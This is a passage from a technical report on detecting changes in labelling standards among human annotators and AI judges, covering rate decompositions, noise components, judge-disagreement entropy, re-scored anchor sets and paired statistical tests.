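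Averaging the two rounds is a convention. If annotators had applied round 2's standard to round 1's replies, the rate would have been 20% instead of 18%, a difference of 2 points. If they had applied round 1's standard to round 2's replies, it would have been 26% instead of 30%, a difference of 4 points. The second difference is larger because borderline replies, the only ones whose labelling changed, were twice as common in round 2. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version that reports this interaction between case mix and labelling separately. With round 1 as the baseline, it attributes 8 points to case mix, 2 to labelling and 2 to the interaction, which the averaged version splits equally between the other two. A developer who wants to know how much the new standard has inflated the current rate needs the 4-point figure.

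Economists use a regression version of Kitagawa's method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which comes from two 1973 papers on wage gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is the special case with a yes-or-no outcome, categorical explanatory variables, and ordinary least squares regression. The regression version can also handle continuous features, such as reply length. Kitagawa's method needs only the proportions, so an outsider can apply it to a published table without seeing individual labels.

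A feature that predicts the labels well may still explain none of the change in them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* notes that race may be a significant predictor of whether a person is poor, yet explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years if the population's racial composition hardly changed. In the chatbot example, a borderline reply was five times as likely as an easy one to receive a violation label in round 1, but the case-mix part would still have been zero if borderline replies had remained at 20% of the total.

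The estimates also have sampling error. With 1,000 replies in each round and one label per reply, the 95% interval for the 3-point labelling part runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points, even if the labels are independent. The interval includes zero, so samples of this size could not rule out that labelling within categories had stayed the same.

### Turnover and drift within annotators

The labelling part can itself be split by annotator. Suppose half the borderline labels in each round come from people who worked in both rounds, and these people mark 50% of borderline replies as violations both times. The annotators who left after round 1 also marked 50%, but the newcomers mark 70%. If s is the stayers' share of the labels, and it is the same in both rounds, then for borderline replies

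q₂ − q₁ = s × (change in the stayers' rate) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' rate − leavers' rate)

This gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. Multiplying by 0.30, the average share of cases that are borderline replies, gives the 3 points in the table, so the whole within-category change comes from turnover. If the stayers' share of the work, s, also changes, the formula needs a third term equal to the change in s times the difference between the stayers' average rate and everyone else's.

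The pool's overall figures could also have the opposite explanation. If the stayers had gone from 50% to 70% and the newcomers had marked 50%, the pool would still have moved from 50% to 60%, but all of the change would have come from drift within annotators. A supervisor would need to retrain the newcomers in the first case and the stayers in the second.

Splitting the data also makes the estimates less precise. With 1,000 replies per round, the stayers label 100 borderline replies in round 1 and 200 in round 2, so their estimated change of zero has a 95% interval of about 12 percentage points either way. The 20-point gap between newcomers and leavers has an interval of about 8 to 32 points, so there is stronger evidence that the newcomers are stricter. Accounting for the small number of annotators would widen both intervals.

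### Where the division fails

The labelling part measures changed labelling only if the categories capture everything about the cases that affects their labels. Suppose that in both rounds annotators mark 40% of mild borderline replies and 80% of serious ones as violations. If serious replies made up a quarter of the borderline group in round 1 and half of it in round 2, the group's violation rate would rise from 50% to 60% without any change in standards. All 12 points would come from the case mix, but the decomposition above would still attribute 3 to labelling. Researchers who use the Oaxaca-Blinder method call the corresponding part "unexplained". *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that this part includes the effects of unobserved factors.

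The opposite error can occur when annotators both label the replies and sort them into categories. A stricter annotator might call more replies borderline, and the decomposition would then count some of that strictness as case mix. A team can avoid this by sorting the replies by features that do not depend on the annotators' judgement, or by applying the same version of a classifier to both rounds.

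The method also requires both rounds to contain each kind of case. Suppose the chatbot starts accepting photographs between the rounds, and 10% of the replies in round 2 concern pictures of pill packets. Annotators mark 90% of these replies and, as in round 1, 50% of the other borderline ones. The photograph replies have no round 1 rate to average with the 90%. If the team puts them in the borderline category anyway, that category's rate rises to 60%. The decomposition again gives a 3-point labelling effect, even though annotators did not change how they labelled any kind of reply that occurred in both rounds.

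The division between turnover and drift within annotators also assumes that the team assigns cases to annotators at random within each category. The mild and serious replies show how this assumption can fail. If half of the borderline group is serious in round 2, but serious replies make up 75% of the newcomers' borderline cases and only 25% of the stayers', the newcomers will mark 70% and the stayers 50%. These are the rates in the example, even though every annotator applies the same standard.

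Random assignment rules out this explanation even if the team has never noticed the difference between mild and serious replies. Newcomers and stayers would receive the same proportion of serious replies in round 2, so both would mark 60% if they were equally strict. If leavers and stayers had not differed in round 1, a 20-point gap between newcomers and stayers in round 2 would be good evidence that the newcomers are stricter than the people they replaced. The stayers' constant 50% would be harder to interpret, because they could have become more lenient while their cases became more serious.

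### Reweighting the cases

Hand-made categories become unwieldy if a team wants to account for topic, length, language and a dozen other features. Reweighting uses a classifier to make the rounds comparable instead. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a version for finding out why a prediction model does worse on new data. They decompose the model's average loss, but the algebra also works with the violation label in place of the loss:

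1. Combine the cases from both rounds and train a classifier to estimate, from their features, which round each case came from.
2. Weight each round 1 case by its estimated probability of having come from round 2, and each round 2 case by its estimated probability of having come from round 1. If one round is larger, correct for the difference in size.
3. Calculate the weighted violation rate in each round. The difference between the two is the labelling part. The gaps between the weighted and unweighted rates are the case-mix parts.

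Cases that are typical of only one round receive little weight. Each kind of case has a share of the shared mix proportional to m₁(x)m₂(x) / [m₁(x) + m₂(x)]. In the original example, this mix is 72% easy and 28% borderline, and the weighted violation rates are 21.2% in the first round and 24.0% in the second. The rise from 18% to 30% therefore consists of 3.2 points from moving from the first round's mix to the shared mix, 2.8 from labelling, and 6.0 from moving from the shared mix to the second round's. Kitagawa's labelling part was slightly larger, at 3 points, because averaging the two mixes gives borderline replies a share of 30%.

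The methods differ more when a kind of case appears in only one round. The photographs would have zero weight in the shared mix, so the labelling part would be zero and all 12 points would count as case mix. This is correct for the kinds of reply that appear in both rounds, but it doesn't show whether the round 1 annotators would also have marked 90% of the photographs.

Reweighting still depends on having the right features, as an experiment by Cai and colleagues shows. They trained a model to predict employment from census data for West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to a change in the relationship between people's features and their employment. When they trained a new West Virginia model that included education, its accuracy in Maryland was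 70%. The apparent change in the relationship was mostly due to the difference in education between the two populations. For the same reason, an unmeasured change in how serious the replies are would look like label drift.

The choice of features can also determine which part of a change looks largest. Cai and colleagues compared two models that classified land use from satellite images, both of which did worse on later images. They divided each model's drop in performance using the features that model had learned. For the standard model, most of the drop came from a change in the distribution of those features. The other model had learned features that made earlier and later images hard to tell apart, and most of its drop came from a change in the relationship between features and labels. Its overall accuracy on the later images was no better than the standard model's.

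Adding features does not always help. A feature that reveals the date, such as the name of a newly launched drug, lets the classifier identify the round almost perfectly and leaves few comparable cases. Features should describe what makes a case hard to label, and a team should check how many cases still carry substantial weight before trusting the result.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Turnover can change a pool's labels because people differ, so the likely size of the change depends on how much they differ. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgements of the same case "system noise". *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies their ideas to radiation oncology, gives two equations:

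mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the average error. Level noise is variation between people's average judgments, such as when one oncologist consistently outlines larger treatment areas than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, such as when an oncologist outlines larger areas only for certain tumours. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which comes from passing conditions such as fatigue.

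These types of noise correspond to variance components. If labeller a scores case i on occasion o, the score can be written as

y(i, a, o) = μ + c(i) + l(a) + s(i, a) + e(i, a, o)

Here μ is the overall mean, c(i) is how much the case differs from it, l(a) is the labeller's level, s(i, a) is the labeller's stable reaction to that case, and e(i, a, o) is what changes from one occasion to the next. If these terms are independent, level noise² is the variance of l, occasion noise² is the variance of e, and pattern noise² is the variance of s plus the variance of e. To estimate s and e separately, the same labeller must score the same case more than once.

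We can use the noise components to calculate how much disagreement to expect when no labeller's standards have changed. Two scores for the same case have an expected squared difference of 2 × occasion noise² if the same labeller gives both, and 2 × system noise² if different labellers do. Replacing a labeller therefore increases the expected disagreement between rounds, even if the new labeller is no stricter on average than the old one.

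Level noise also determines how far turnover is likely to move the pool by chance. Suppose violation rates on borderline replies have a standard deviation of 15 points among the people a company might hire. If five annotators leave and the company replaces them at random, the gap between the leavers' average and the newcomers' average has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2/5), or about 9.5 points. A gap of 10 points would be unremarkable, but a gap of 20 would suggest a change in recruitment or training.

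Differences between labellers can be larger than differences between cases. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings of 193,128 biomedical papers by 12,649 experts on a three-point scale. In the simplest model, the experts' severity accounted for 26% of the variance and differences between papers for 18%. A fuller model also let experts give different weight to attributes such as novelty. Experts then accounted for 61% of the variance (11.5% from their severity and 49.5% from their weightings), against 7% for papers and journals together. When the researchers shuffled the attributes at random, the share from weightings fell to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility alone does not explain the original share.

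These shares probably exaggerate the noise. The experts chose which papers to rate, and each paper averaged only about 1.2 ratings, so someone who reviewed only outstanding work could look lenient. The experts also chose the tags that the researchers used to derive the attributes. Restricting the data to papers and experts with at least two ratings reduced the variance from severity but barely changed the variance from weightings. The models have no term for time, so they cannot show whether an expert's standard drifted.

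AI judges show occasion noise when they score the same answer repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and attributed 44.7% of the variance to random variation within questions. But the study's reliability coefficients imply 42% for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. The combined figure is higher than both, perhaps because it also counts systematic differences between the two judges as noise.

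Differences between AI judges tend to be larger than one judge's variation from run to run. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared three judges and also ran one judge ten times. The standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221 between judges, depending on the metric, and 0.043 to 0.054 between runs. The paper describes the between-judge variance as 2 to 4 times larger, but those figures are ratios of standard deviations. The variance is roughly 5 to 17 times larger.

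Scoring more cases does not reduce a judge's offset, which is its consistent tendency to score higher or lower than other judges. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between MT-Bench's test scenarios were the largest source of variance in a single score. But at the default settings, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark's overall result, because averaging over many scenarios reduces every source of variance except the judge's offset. A team that replaces its judge can therefore expect its average score to shift, even with a large sample.

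Measuring drift requires two more terms in the model: r(t), a shift in round t that all labellers share, and d(a, t), the amount by which labeller a departs from that shift. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a similar structure for a panel of AI judges, with one effect for each judge, one for each experimental condition, and one for each judge's deviation under that condition. Its conditions are deliberate changes to the judging task, but rounds could replace them. A shared shift changes the bias without adding system noise, so detecting it still requires an anchor set or equivalent cases, as it does with agreement coefficients.

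### Entropy across AI judges

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, studied disagreement among AI judges over written rules. They tried to reduce it with two techniques from law: telling the judges which method of interpretation to use, and rewriting the rules. They adapted 56 rules from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. Using 5,000 chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, they asked each judge whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule.

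They measured disagreement on each conversation as the entropy of the verdicts:

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of judges that gave verdict y. With five judges, H is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The first experiment used a panel of five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and compared a baseline prompt with prompts that each imposed one of 12 methods of interpretation, most of them adapted from legal canons. The table gives the average entropy over the 5,000 conversations.

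| What the reply must do | No method | Lowest with a method | Highest with a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 (treat any list as exhaustive) | 0.79 |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (give every word some effect) | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (treat any list as exhaustive) | 0.67 |
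| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (follow the rule's purpose, or reconcile its parts) | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 (reconcile the rule's parts) | 0.57 |

Disagreement usually fell, but no method worked best for every rule, and some methods increased disagreement slightly. The prompts that imposed a method also included an instruction that many rules contain ambiguities the judges must resolve. The baseline prompt did not include this instruction, which may account for some of the improvement.

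Without a specified method of interpretation, the models mostly favoured broad readings, though to different degrees and not for every rule. Replacing one judge model with another can therefore change the default reading of a rule even when the rule itself is unchanged.

In the second experiment, a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied all 12 methods, acting as 12 different interpreters. A smaller model rewrote the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. One approach prompted the smaller model for ten candidates at a time and kept the one with the lowest entropy. The other used reinforcement learning to reward agreement and penalise large edits. Seven people assessed whether each rewrite had substantially changed the rule's meaning. The best rewrites that a majority accepted had these entropies on the 5,000 conversations:

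| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Entropy | Rewritten wording | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | 0.265 | "not promote or condone" | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" | 0.345 | "not infringe upon" | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | "respect" | 0.317 | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | "minimize" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.033 |
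| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" | 0.337 | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.016 |

Some of these rewrites change what a rule means. If the rules are read literally, a pancake recipe violates a rule that every reply must oppose torture but satisfies a rule against promoting torture. The paper acknowledges this difference, but its discussion swaps the two wordings. This report treats a rewrite as a guideline revision and does not count any resulting change in labels as label drift.

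The prompt-based approach sometimes changed the meaning much more. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every reply include an original "song or rhyme" promoting positive behaviour. The seven assessors gave this rewrite an average of −0.86 on a scale from −1 (meaning significantly changed) to 1 (mostly preserved). Interpreters can easily agree on such a rule, because almost every ordinary reply breaks it. A majority of the assessors accepted only one of this approach's five rewrites, the one for the privacy rule.

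Entropy also depends on which interpreters are on the panel. The rule about equality had the highest entropy across the five models, at 0.81. But when Qwen2.5-32B applied the 12 methods to it, the maximum entropy was 0.029, the lowest of all the rules. Differences between the methods evidently don't explain all the disagreement between models. The rule against specific medical advice was also among the most stable for Qwen2.5-32B, with a maximum of 0.043. This is weak evidence that the model would apply the rule consistently to borderline medical replies, since most conversations in a general sample have nothing to do with medicine.

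The study used one version of each model and did not repeat the measurements later, so it measured how much interpretations vary, not how they change over time. Comparing entropy between rounds would not be enough to detect drift. Suppose three of five judges find that a reply complies in round 1, and all five find that it does not in round 2. Entropy falls from 0.97 to 0, which looks like an improvement in consistency, but the majority verdict has reversed. If four of the five judges instead find that the reply complies in round 1 and four find that it does not in round 2, the verdict also reverses, but entropy stays at 0.72.

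Pooling the verdicts from both rounds reveals this kind of shift. In the last example, the ten pooled verdicts split evenly, so their entropy is 1, which is 0.28 higher than the average entropy of the two rounds. This excess is zero when both rounds have the same split and grows as the splits become more different. With only five judges, it will often be above zero by chance, so a team should compare it with the excess between repeated runs of the same panel.

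## Re-scored examination answers: paired tests for a changed standard

A decomposition can adjust only for case features that a team has recorded. If annotators in both rounds label the same cases, the case mix is identical, even in features the team didn't record. Testing organisations do this when they reuse exam questions that need written answers, and they call it trend scoring. The annotators for the later exam rescore a sample of answers from the earlier one.

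The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government programme that tests samples of schoolchildren, routinely uses trend scoring, in which current annotators re-score a pool of answers from a prior assessment. Comparing the new scores with the old ones gives the "cross-year reliability". In 2020, for example, annotators re-scored 1,000 answers from 2012 to each of three reading questions for nine-year-olds. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the programme, reports agreement of 77%, 93% and 83%, with kappas of 0.66, 0.86 and 0.69, in *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. For questions with four to six score points, NCES expects a kappa above 0.6 and a cross-year agreement within 10 percent of the agreement between annotators in the earlier year.

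These agreement rates don't show whether scores rose or fell. On the question with 77% agreement, the other 23% of answers could all have scored lower in 2020, or half could have scored lower and half higher. Only the first pattern would bias a comparison of the two years' students. NAEP's scoring supervisors can also calculate a t statistic for each question. NCES's *t statistics* describes this as a way to flag inconsistent scoring within or across years.

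### Three tests for a directional shift

Suppose a team draws 400 chatbot replies at random from the first round and gives them to the second round's annotators. The new labels match the old ones on 340 replies. Of the other 60, 38 switch into "violation" and 22 switch out. McNemar's test uses only the switches. If the standard has not changed, each switch is as likely to go one way as the other, so the 60 switches should behave like coin tosses. With b switches in and c switches out, the test statistic is

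χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 16² / 60 = 4.27

An imbalance this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The estimated shift is 16 out of 400, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. With only a dozen or so switches, the team should use exact binomial probabilities instead of the χ² approximation.

The paired t-test subtracts each case's first score from its second and divides the average difference by its standard error:

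t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of cases. With "violation" coded as 1 and "no violation" as 0, t is 2.07 for the 400 replies. The square root of McNemar's 4.27 is also 2.07, so with two categories it hardly matters which test a team uses.

The tests differ when there are more categories. In this invented example, annotators score 300 answers from 0 to 2 in each of two rounds:

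| First score | Second score 0 | Second score 1 | Second score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8 | 2 | 90 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 102 | 96 | 102 | 300 |

The average score is exactly 1 in both rounds, so t is 0. But the later annotators gave the middle score to 96 answers instead of 120. The Stuart-Maxwell test checks whether the totals for all the categories have stayed the same, a condition called marginal homogeneity. Its statistic is

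Q = d′ V⁻¹ d

The vector d contains the change in each category's total, leaving out one category because the changes must sum to zero. The first total minus the second is −12 for score 0 and 24 for score 1. V is the covariance matrix of these changes if the true totals are equal. Its diagonal entries are the numbers of answers that entered or left each category, here 32 and 56. The off-diagonal entry is minus the number that moved between the two categories, here −28. Q is 10.3. With three categories and equal true totals, Q follows a χ² distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the probability of a value at least this high is about 0.006. With two categories, Q reduces to McNemar's statistic.

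Sgammato and Donoghue (2018), in *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift*, compared Q with the paired t-test in two simulation studies. The first generated data from the trend-scoring tables of a real assessment, and the second controlled the category totals directly. Both tests had acceptable false-alarm rates when the totals were the same, and both had good power when scores moved in one direction. When the shifts balanced across categories, as in the table above, the t-test had little power but Q performed well. Q also flagged almost every question that the t-test flagged.

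### Choosing anchors by their first label

These tests assume that the sample reflects how often each label occurred in the first round. Testing organisations often depart from this on purpose, because if few students earned the top score, a random sample will contain too few top-scoring answers to check how later annotators treat them. A balanced design takes equal numbers of answers from each score category, a proportional design keeps the original distribution, and a mixed design combines the two. NAEP uses a mixed design, according to *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a report from the US testing organisation ETS.

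A balanced anchor set seems natural for rare violations too, but it can create a large shift where none exists. The annotators with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, for example, mark 14% of replies as violations when the prevalence is 5%. Suppose the team picks 100 replies that annotators first labelled "violation" and 100 that they first labelled "no violation", then has equally accurate annotators label them again:

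1. Of the 100 replies first labelled "violation", only about 32 are true violations. The annotators mark 90% of those and 10% of the other 68, or about 36 in total.
2. Of the 100 replies first labelled "no violation", fewer than one is a true violation. The annotators mark about 10 of the 100.
3. In total, they mark about 46 of the 200, or 23%. In the first round, the figure was 50% by construction.

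McNemar's test on 64 switches out and 10 switches in gives a χ² of 39. If the test's assumptions held, a value this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. The annotators' standard is the same, but a manager would conclude from this result that they had become much more lenient.

This is regression towards the mean. A "violation" label depends partly on the reply's content and partly on the annotator's error. Selecting replies by that label therefore also selects for errors, which the next annotator is unlikely to repeat. The "no violation" group contains far fewer errors, because violations are rare and so there are few to miss. The errors in the two groups therefore don't offset each other unless the team weights each group by how common its label was.

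Weighting removes the false shift. In the first round, 14% of replies received the label "violation", so the expected rate on re-labelling is 0.14 × 35.7% + 0.86 × 10.5%, which is 14%, the original rate. The estimate has a 95% interval of about 5 points either way. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 replies first labelled "no violation", because each represents many more replies than a reply first labelled "violation" does. Balancing the set gives the team more disputed violations to inspect but a slightly less precise estimate of the overall shift than a proportional set of 28 positives and 172 negatives would.

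Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) found in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that reweighting a table of re-scored answers corrects the expected values of the agreement rate and the t statistic, but does not guarantee that they follow their usual sampling distributions. A team should therefore calculate the standard error separately for each group of anchors and combine the results, rather than put the weighted counts into an ordinary McNemar test.

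The error comes from using the wrong sampling model. An ordinary two-way table follows a multinomial distribution, in which any case can fall into any cell and the totals of both rounds vary by chance. When a team chooses how many anchors to take from each first label, it fixes the first-round totals, so only the second labels can vary. The cases with each first label then have their own multinomial distribution, and the product of these distributions is a product-multinomial model for the whole table. A team can use such a table to estimate how likely each second label is given the first, but the table's overall totals depend partly on the team's choices.

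Donoghue and Sgammato illustrate the problem with annotators who, on the second occasion, give scores of 1 and 2 equally often, whatever the first score was. If the first scores of 100 answers were split evenly between 1 and 2, the paired t-test shows no change. If 90 answers first received a 2, the later annotators look much stricter (t = 6.83). If 80 first received a 1, the later annotators look more lenient (t = −4.66). The printed table appears to have its axis labels swapped.

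### Why kappa depends on the design and the odds ratio does not

Kappa does not solve this problem. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, worked out its expected value when scoring has not changed. Suppose annotators score answers as 0 or 1. Let h be the share of the anchors that first scored 1, and let a₁ and a₀ be the probabilities that an answer which first scored 1 or 0, respectively, scores 1 the second time. Their result is equivalent to

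kappa = 2h(1 − h)(a₁ − a₀) / [h(1 − c) + (1 − h)c]

where c = ha₁ + (1 − h)a₀ is the share of the anchors that score 1 the second time. The team chooses h, so it also influences kappa.

In their numerical example, 80% of all answers originally scored 1, a₁ is 0.9 and a₀ is 0.4. The first three rows below show their designs, and the last row uses the same probabilities with a balanced set.

| Anchors that first scored 1 | Anchors that score 1 again or for the first time | Agreement | Kappa | Odds ratio |
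|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the original round | 80% | 84% | 0.50 | 13.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 87% | 0.41 | 13.5 |
| 70% | 75% | 81% | 0.53 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 65% | 75% | 0.50 | 13.5 |

With 90% of the anchors in the higher category, agreement rises and kappa falls even though the annotators behave no differently. Under the formula, a balanced set gives the same kappa as a proportional one when there are two categories and scoring has not changed. Sets between the two give a slightly higher kappa, and more lopsided sets give a lower one. A team with a balanced set could therefore see a steady kappa alongside a large false shift in the label rate.

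McClellan and colleagues report that the design could raise kappa by at most about 0.03 but lower it by almost 0.8. A fall that large requires very lopsided sets. If 1s make up between 20% and 80% of both the original round and the anchor set, the range they describe for their examples, the formula allows a fall of at most about 0.19, which is still enough to trigger unnecessary retraining. Quadratic weighted kappa has the same weakness. In their simulations with three score categories, moving 10 or 20 percentage points of the sample between the two lower categories generally raised or lowered it without any change in scoring.

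The odds ratio is different because h cancels out:

odds ratio = [a₁ / (1 − a₁)] / [a₀ / (1 − a₀)]

Doubling the number of anchors that first scored 1 doubles both the number that score 1 again and the number that drop to 0, so their ratio stays the same. In the example, the odds of scoring 1 the second time are 9 to 1 for anchors that first scored 1 and 2 to 3 for the others, so the odds ratio is 13.5 in every row.

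The odds ratio measures how strongly the two sets of scores are associated, and it can stay constant while the standard changes. Suppose the later annotators become stricter and the odds of a 1 halve in both groups, so that a₁ falls from 0.90 to 0.82 and a₀ from 0.40 to 0.25. The odds ratio is still 13.5, although the share of 1s on a proportional anchor set would fall from 80% to 70%. It is therefore useful for checking whether annotators still distinguish the same cases, but not for detecting a change in severity. McClellan and colleagues also note that a single empty cell distorts it and that there is no obvious best version for more than two categories.

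The same example shows how a design can hide drift. If 58% of the anchors had first scored 1, the stricter annotators would also be expected to give 58% of them a 1, because the stricter standard would lower the share by as much as regression towards the mean would raise it. A paired t-test would have no power to detect the change, however large the anchor set.

### Tests that allow for the design

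A valid test can compare the later annotators with what the earlier annotators would have done on a second scoring. Donoghue and Sgammato call this conditional analysis. It requires some answers that two annotators scored in the first round:

1. From those answers, take all that received a particular first score, and record their second scores from the same round.
2. From the anchor set, take all the answers that received the same first score, and record their scores from the later round.
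3. Compare the two groups of scores with a t-test for independent groups, or with Cliff's d, which is the proportion of pairs in which the later score is higher minus the proportion in which it is lower.
4. Repeat this for each first score and combine the results, weighting each by how common that score was in the first round.

In the chatbot example, when one annotator labels a reply a "violation", another annotator in the same round does too about 36% of the time. If the second round's annotators also label 36% of those replies violations, that group shows no evidence of drift. Many teams already collect second labels from the same round to calculate agreement. NCES's *Mathematics Interrater Agreement* states that NAEP has a second person score 5% of answers in large assessments and 25% in smaller ones.

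Donoghue and Sgammato tested both approaches in 78,750 simulated conditions, each repeated 1,000 times. Each answer had a fixed underlying quality, drawn from a normal distribution. They varied the number of anchors from 50 to 1,000, the number of score categories from two to five, and the sampling design. They also varied severity (how difficult it was to earn a high score) and discrimination (how sharply scores rose with quality).

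In the 3,150 conditions without drift, the ordinary paired t-test had a well-controlled false-alarm rate with a proportional design, but the researchers describe its rate with a balanced design as grossly inflated. The mixed design was in between. The choice of design alone explained 40% of the variation in the t-test's false-alarm rate. Stuart's Q, which Sgammato and Donoghue recommended in 2018, had the same problem, so its advantage over the t-test is useful only when the sample is proportional.

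The conditional tests had average false-alarm rates between 1.2% and 2.2% in every design, well under the usual 5%. A few exceptions reached up to 10%, nearly all with 50 anchors and a version of the test that adds up squared results. When there was drift, the tests detected it 75% to 79% of the time on average, depending on the version. The weighted t-test version performed slightly better than the others.

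I would not use these detection rates to plan a study, because they average over the conditions the researchers chose to simulate. Many of these conditions changed severity by half or a whole standard deviation of answer quality, which is large. The tests found nearly all of the largest shifts, but with few anchors they often missed changes in discrimination alone. The simulations also assumed that the first round had as many double-scored answers as anchors. A team that double-scores only 5% of its answers may have fewer.

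Donoghue and Sgammato point out that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another. AI judges add a complication. An old judge that gives identical labels on every run would change none of its labels on the 200 balanced replies, but a new judge with the same sensitivity and specificity and independent errors would mark only about 46 of them. Compared with the repeat run, the new judge would look more lenient on the first 100 and stricter on the other 100. Weighting by the original label frequencies makes these changes cancel, because each represents 9% of all replies. Adding them without weights would suggest that the new judge was more lenient.

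### How many anchors a comparison needs

For a random or proportional anchor set with two categories, the number of cases needed for McNemar's test depends on two quantities. One is ψ, the share of pairs in which the labels differ, and the other is δ, the net shift. A standard approximation is

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. If 10% of cases switch in one direction and 5% in the other, 15% of the pairs are discordant, the true shift is 5 points, and the team needs about 470 anchors. With the same share of discordant pairs, a shift of 10 points requires only about 115.

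| Discordant pairs | Shift of 3 points | Shift of 5 points | Shift of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 75 |
| 15% | 1,310 | 470 | 115 |
| 30% | 2,610 | 940 | 235 |

The number of anchors needed depends almost as much on the noise in the labels as on the size of the shift. A team can estimate ψ from how often two annotators disagreed on the same cases in the first round. Two annotators who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 disagree on 18% of replies, so the team would need about 560 anchors to detect a 5-point shift. Taking the majority vote of three annotators for each label in both rounds would reduce the disagreement but triple the cost per anchor.

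With 100 anchors, a team will usually miss a shift of 5 points, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that the standard is stable. The confidence interval for the shift is more informative because it shows how large a shift the team could have missed. These numbers apply to one planned comparison. A team that tests its anchors every week will eventually get a false alarm unless it uses a sequential test.

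### Who changed, and on which cases

Trend scoring measures a change in the pool's labels, so by itself it can't separate turnover from drift within annotators. Estimating each person's drift requires records of who labelled what, and labels from the same people at more than one time. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* estimates how each annotator's severity changes, but in its design every annotator scores several examinees in each period. Keeping some staff from one administration to the next does not guarantee a stable standard. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* cites several studies in which annotators' characteristics changed between administrations.

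If annotators re-score all the anchors in one session, a batch effect could also look like a lasting change. Mixing the anchors with new cases throughout the round would reduce this risk, as long as the annotators cannot tell which are which.

The anchors may also stop resembling current cases. McClellan and colleagues describe a question on which few students earned the top score the first time it was given, but many did the second time. A proportional sample of the old answers would provide little evidence about the scoring of that category, even though it now matters more. Sometimes no useful comparison is possible. NCES reports no cross-year reliability for the 2008 arts assessment, because the scoring procedures had changed, or for the 2011 writing assessment, which students took on computers for the first time.

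An anchor set from before the chatbot accepted photographs would likewise contain no replies about photographs. A team can add a random sample of those replies now, but it can't measure drift on them until the next round.

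## Repeat labelling by the same people and by new pools

When later annotators re-score an anchor set, some labels change because people are inconsistent, and others change because the new annotators have different standards. To separate these effects, a team can have the same annotator label an item twice, so that any change must come from that person or their working conditions. The team can also have a new pool repeat the whole task, then check whether the new annotators differ from the old ones by more than the old ones differ among themselves.

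### How often annotators agree with themselves

Intra-annotator agreement is the agreement between one person's labels for the same items on two occasions. Researchers rarely report it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of natural language processing papers and found only 56 that did, out of more than 80,000. That is very few, even though many of the others had no reason to measure it. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little information to work out the time between labellings, and most of the rest repeated items within a single session.

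The researchers then ran their own test, in which American crowdworkers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks. The workers decided whether a message was offensive, classified sentiment, judged whether one sentence followed from another, and decided whether a phrase referred to something. Two weeks later, they labelled the same texts again. Thirty people started, and 16 completed both rounds of every task.

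| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with own earlier label | Kappa between people | Kappa within a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Reference | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 0.04 | 0.23 |

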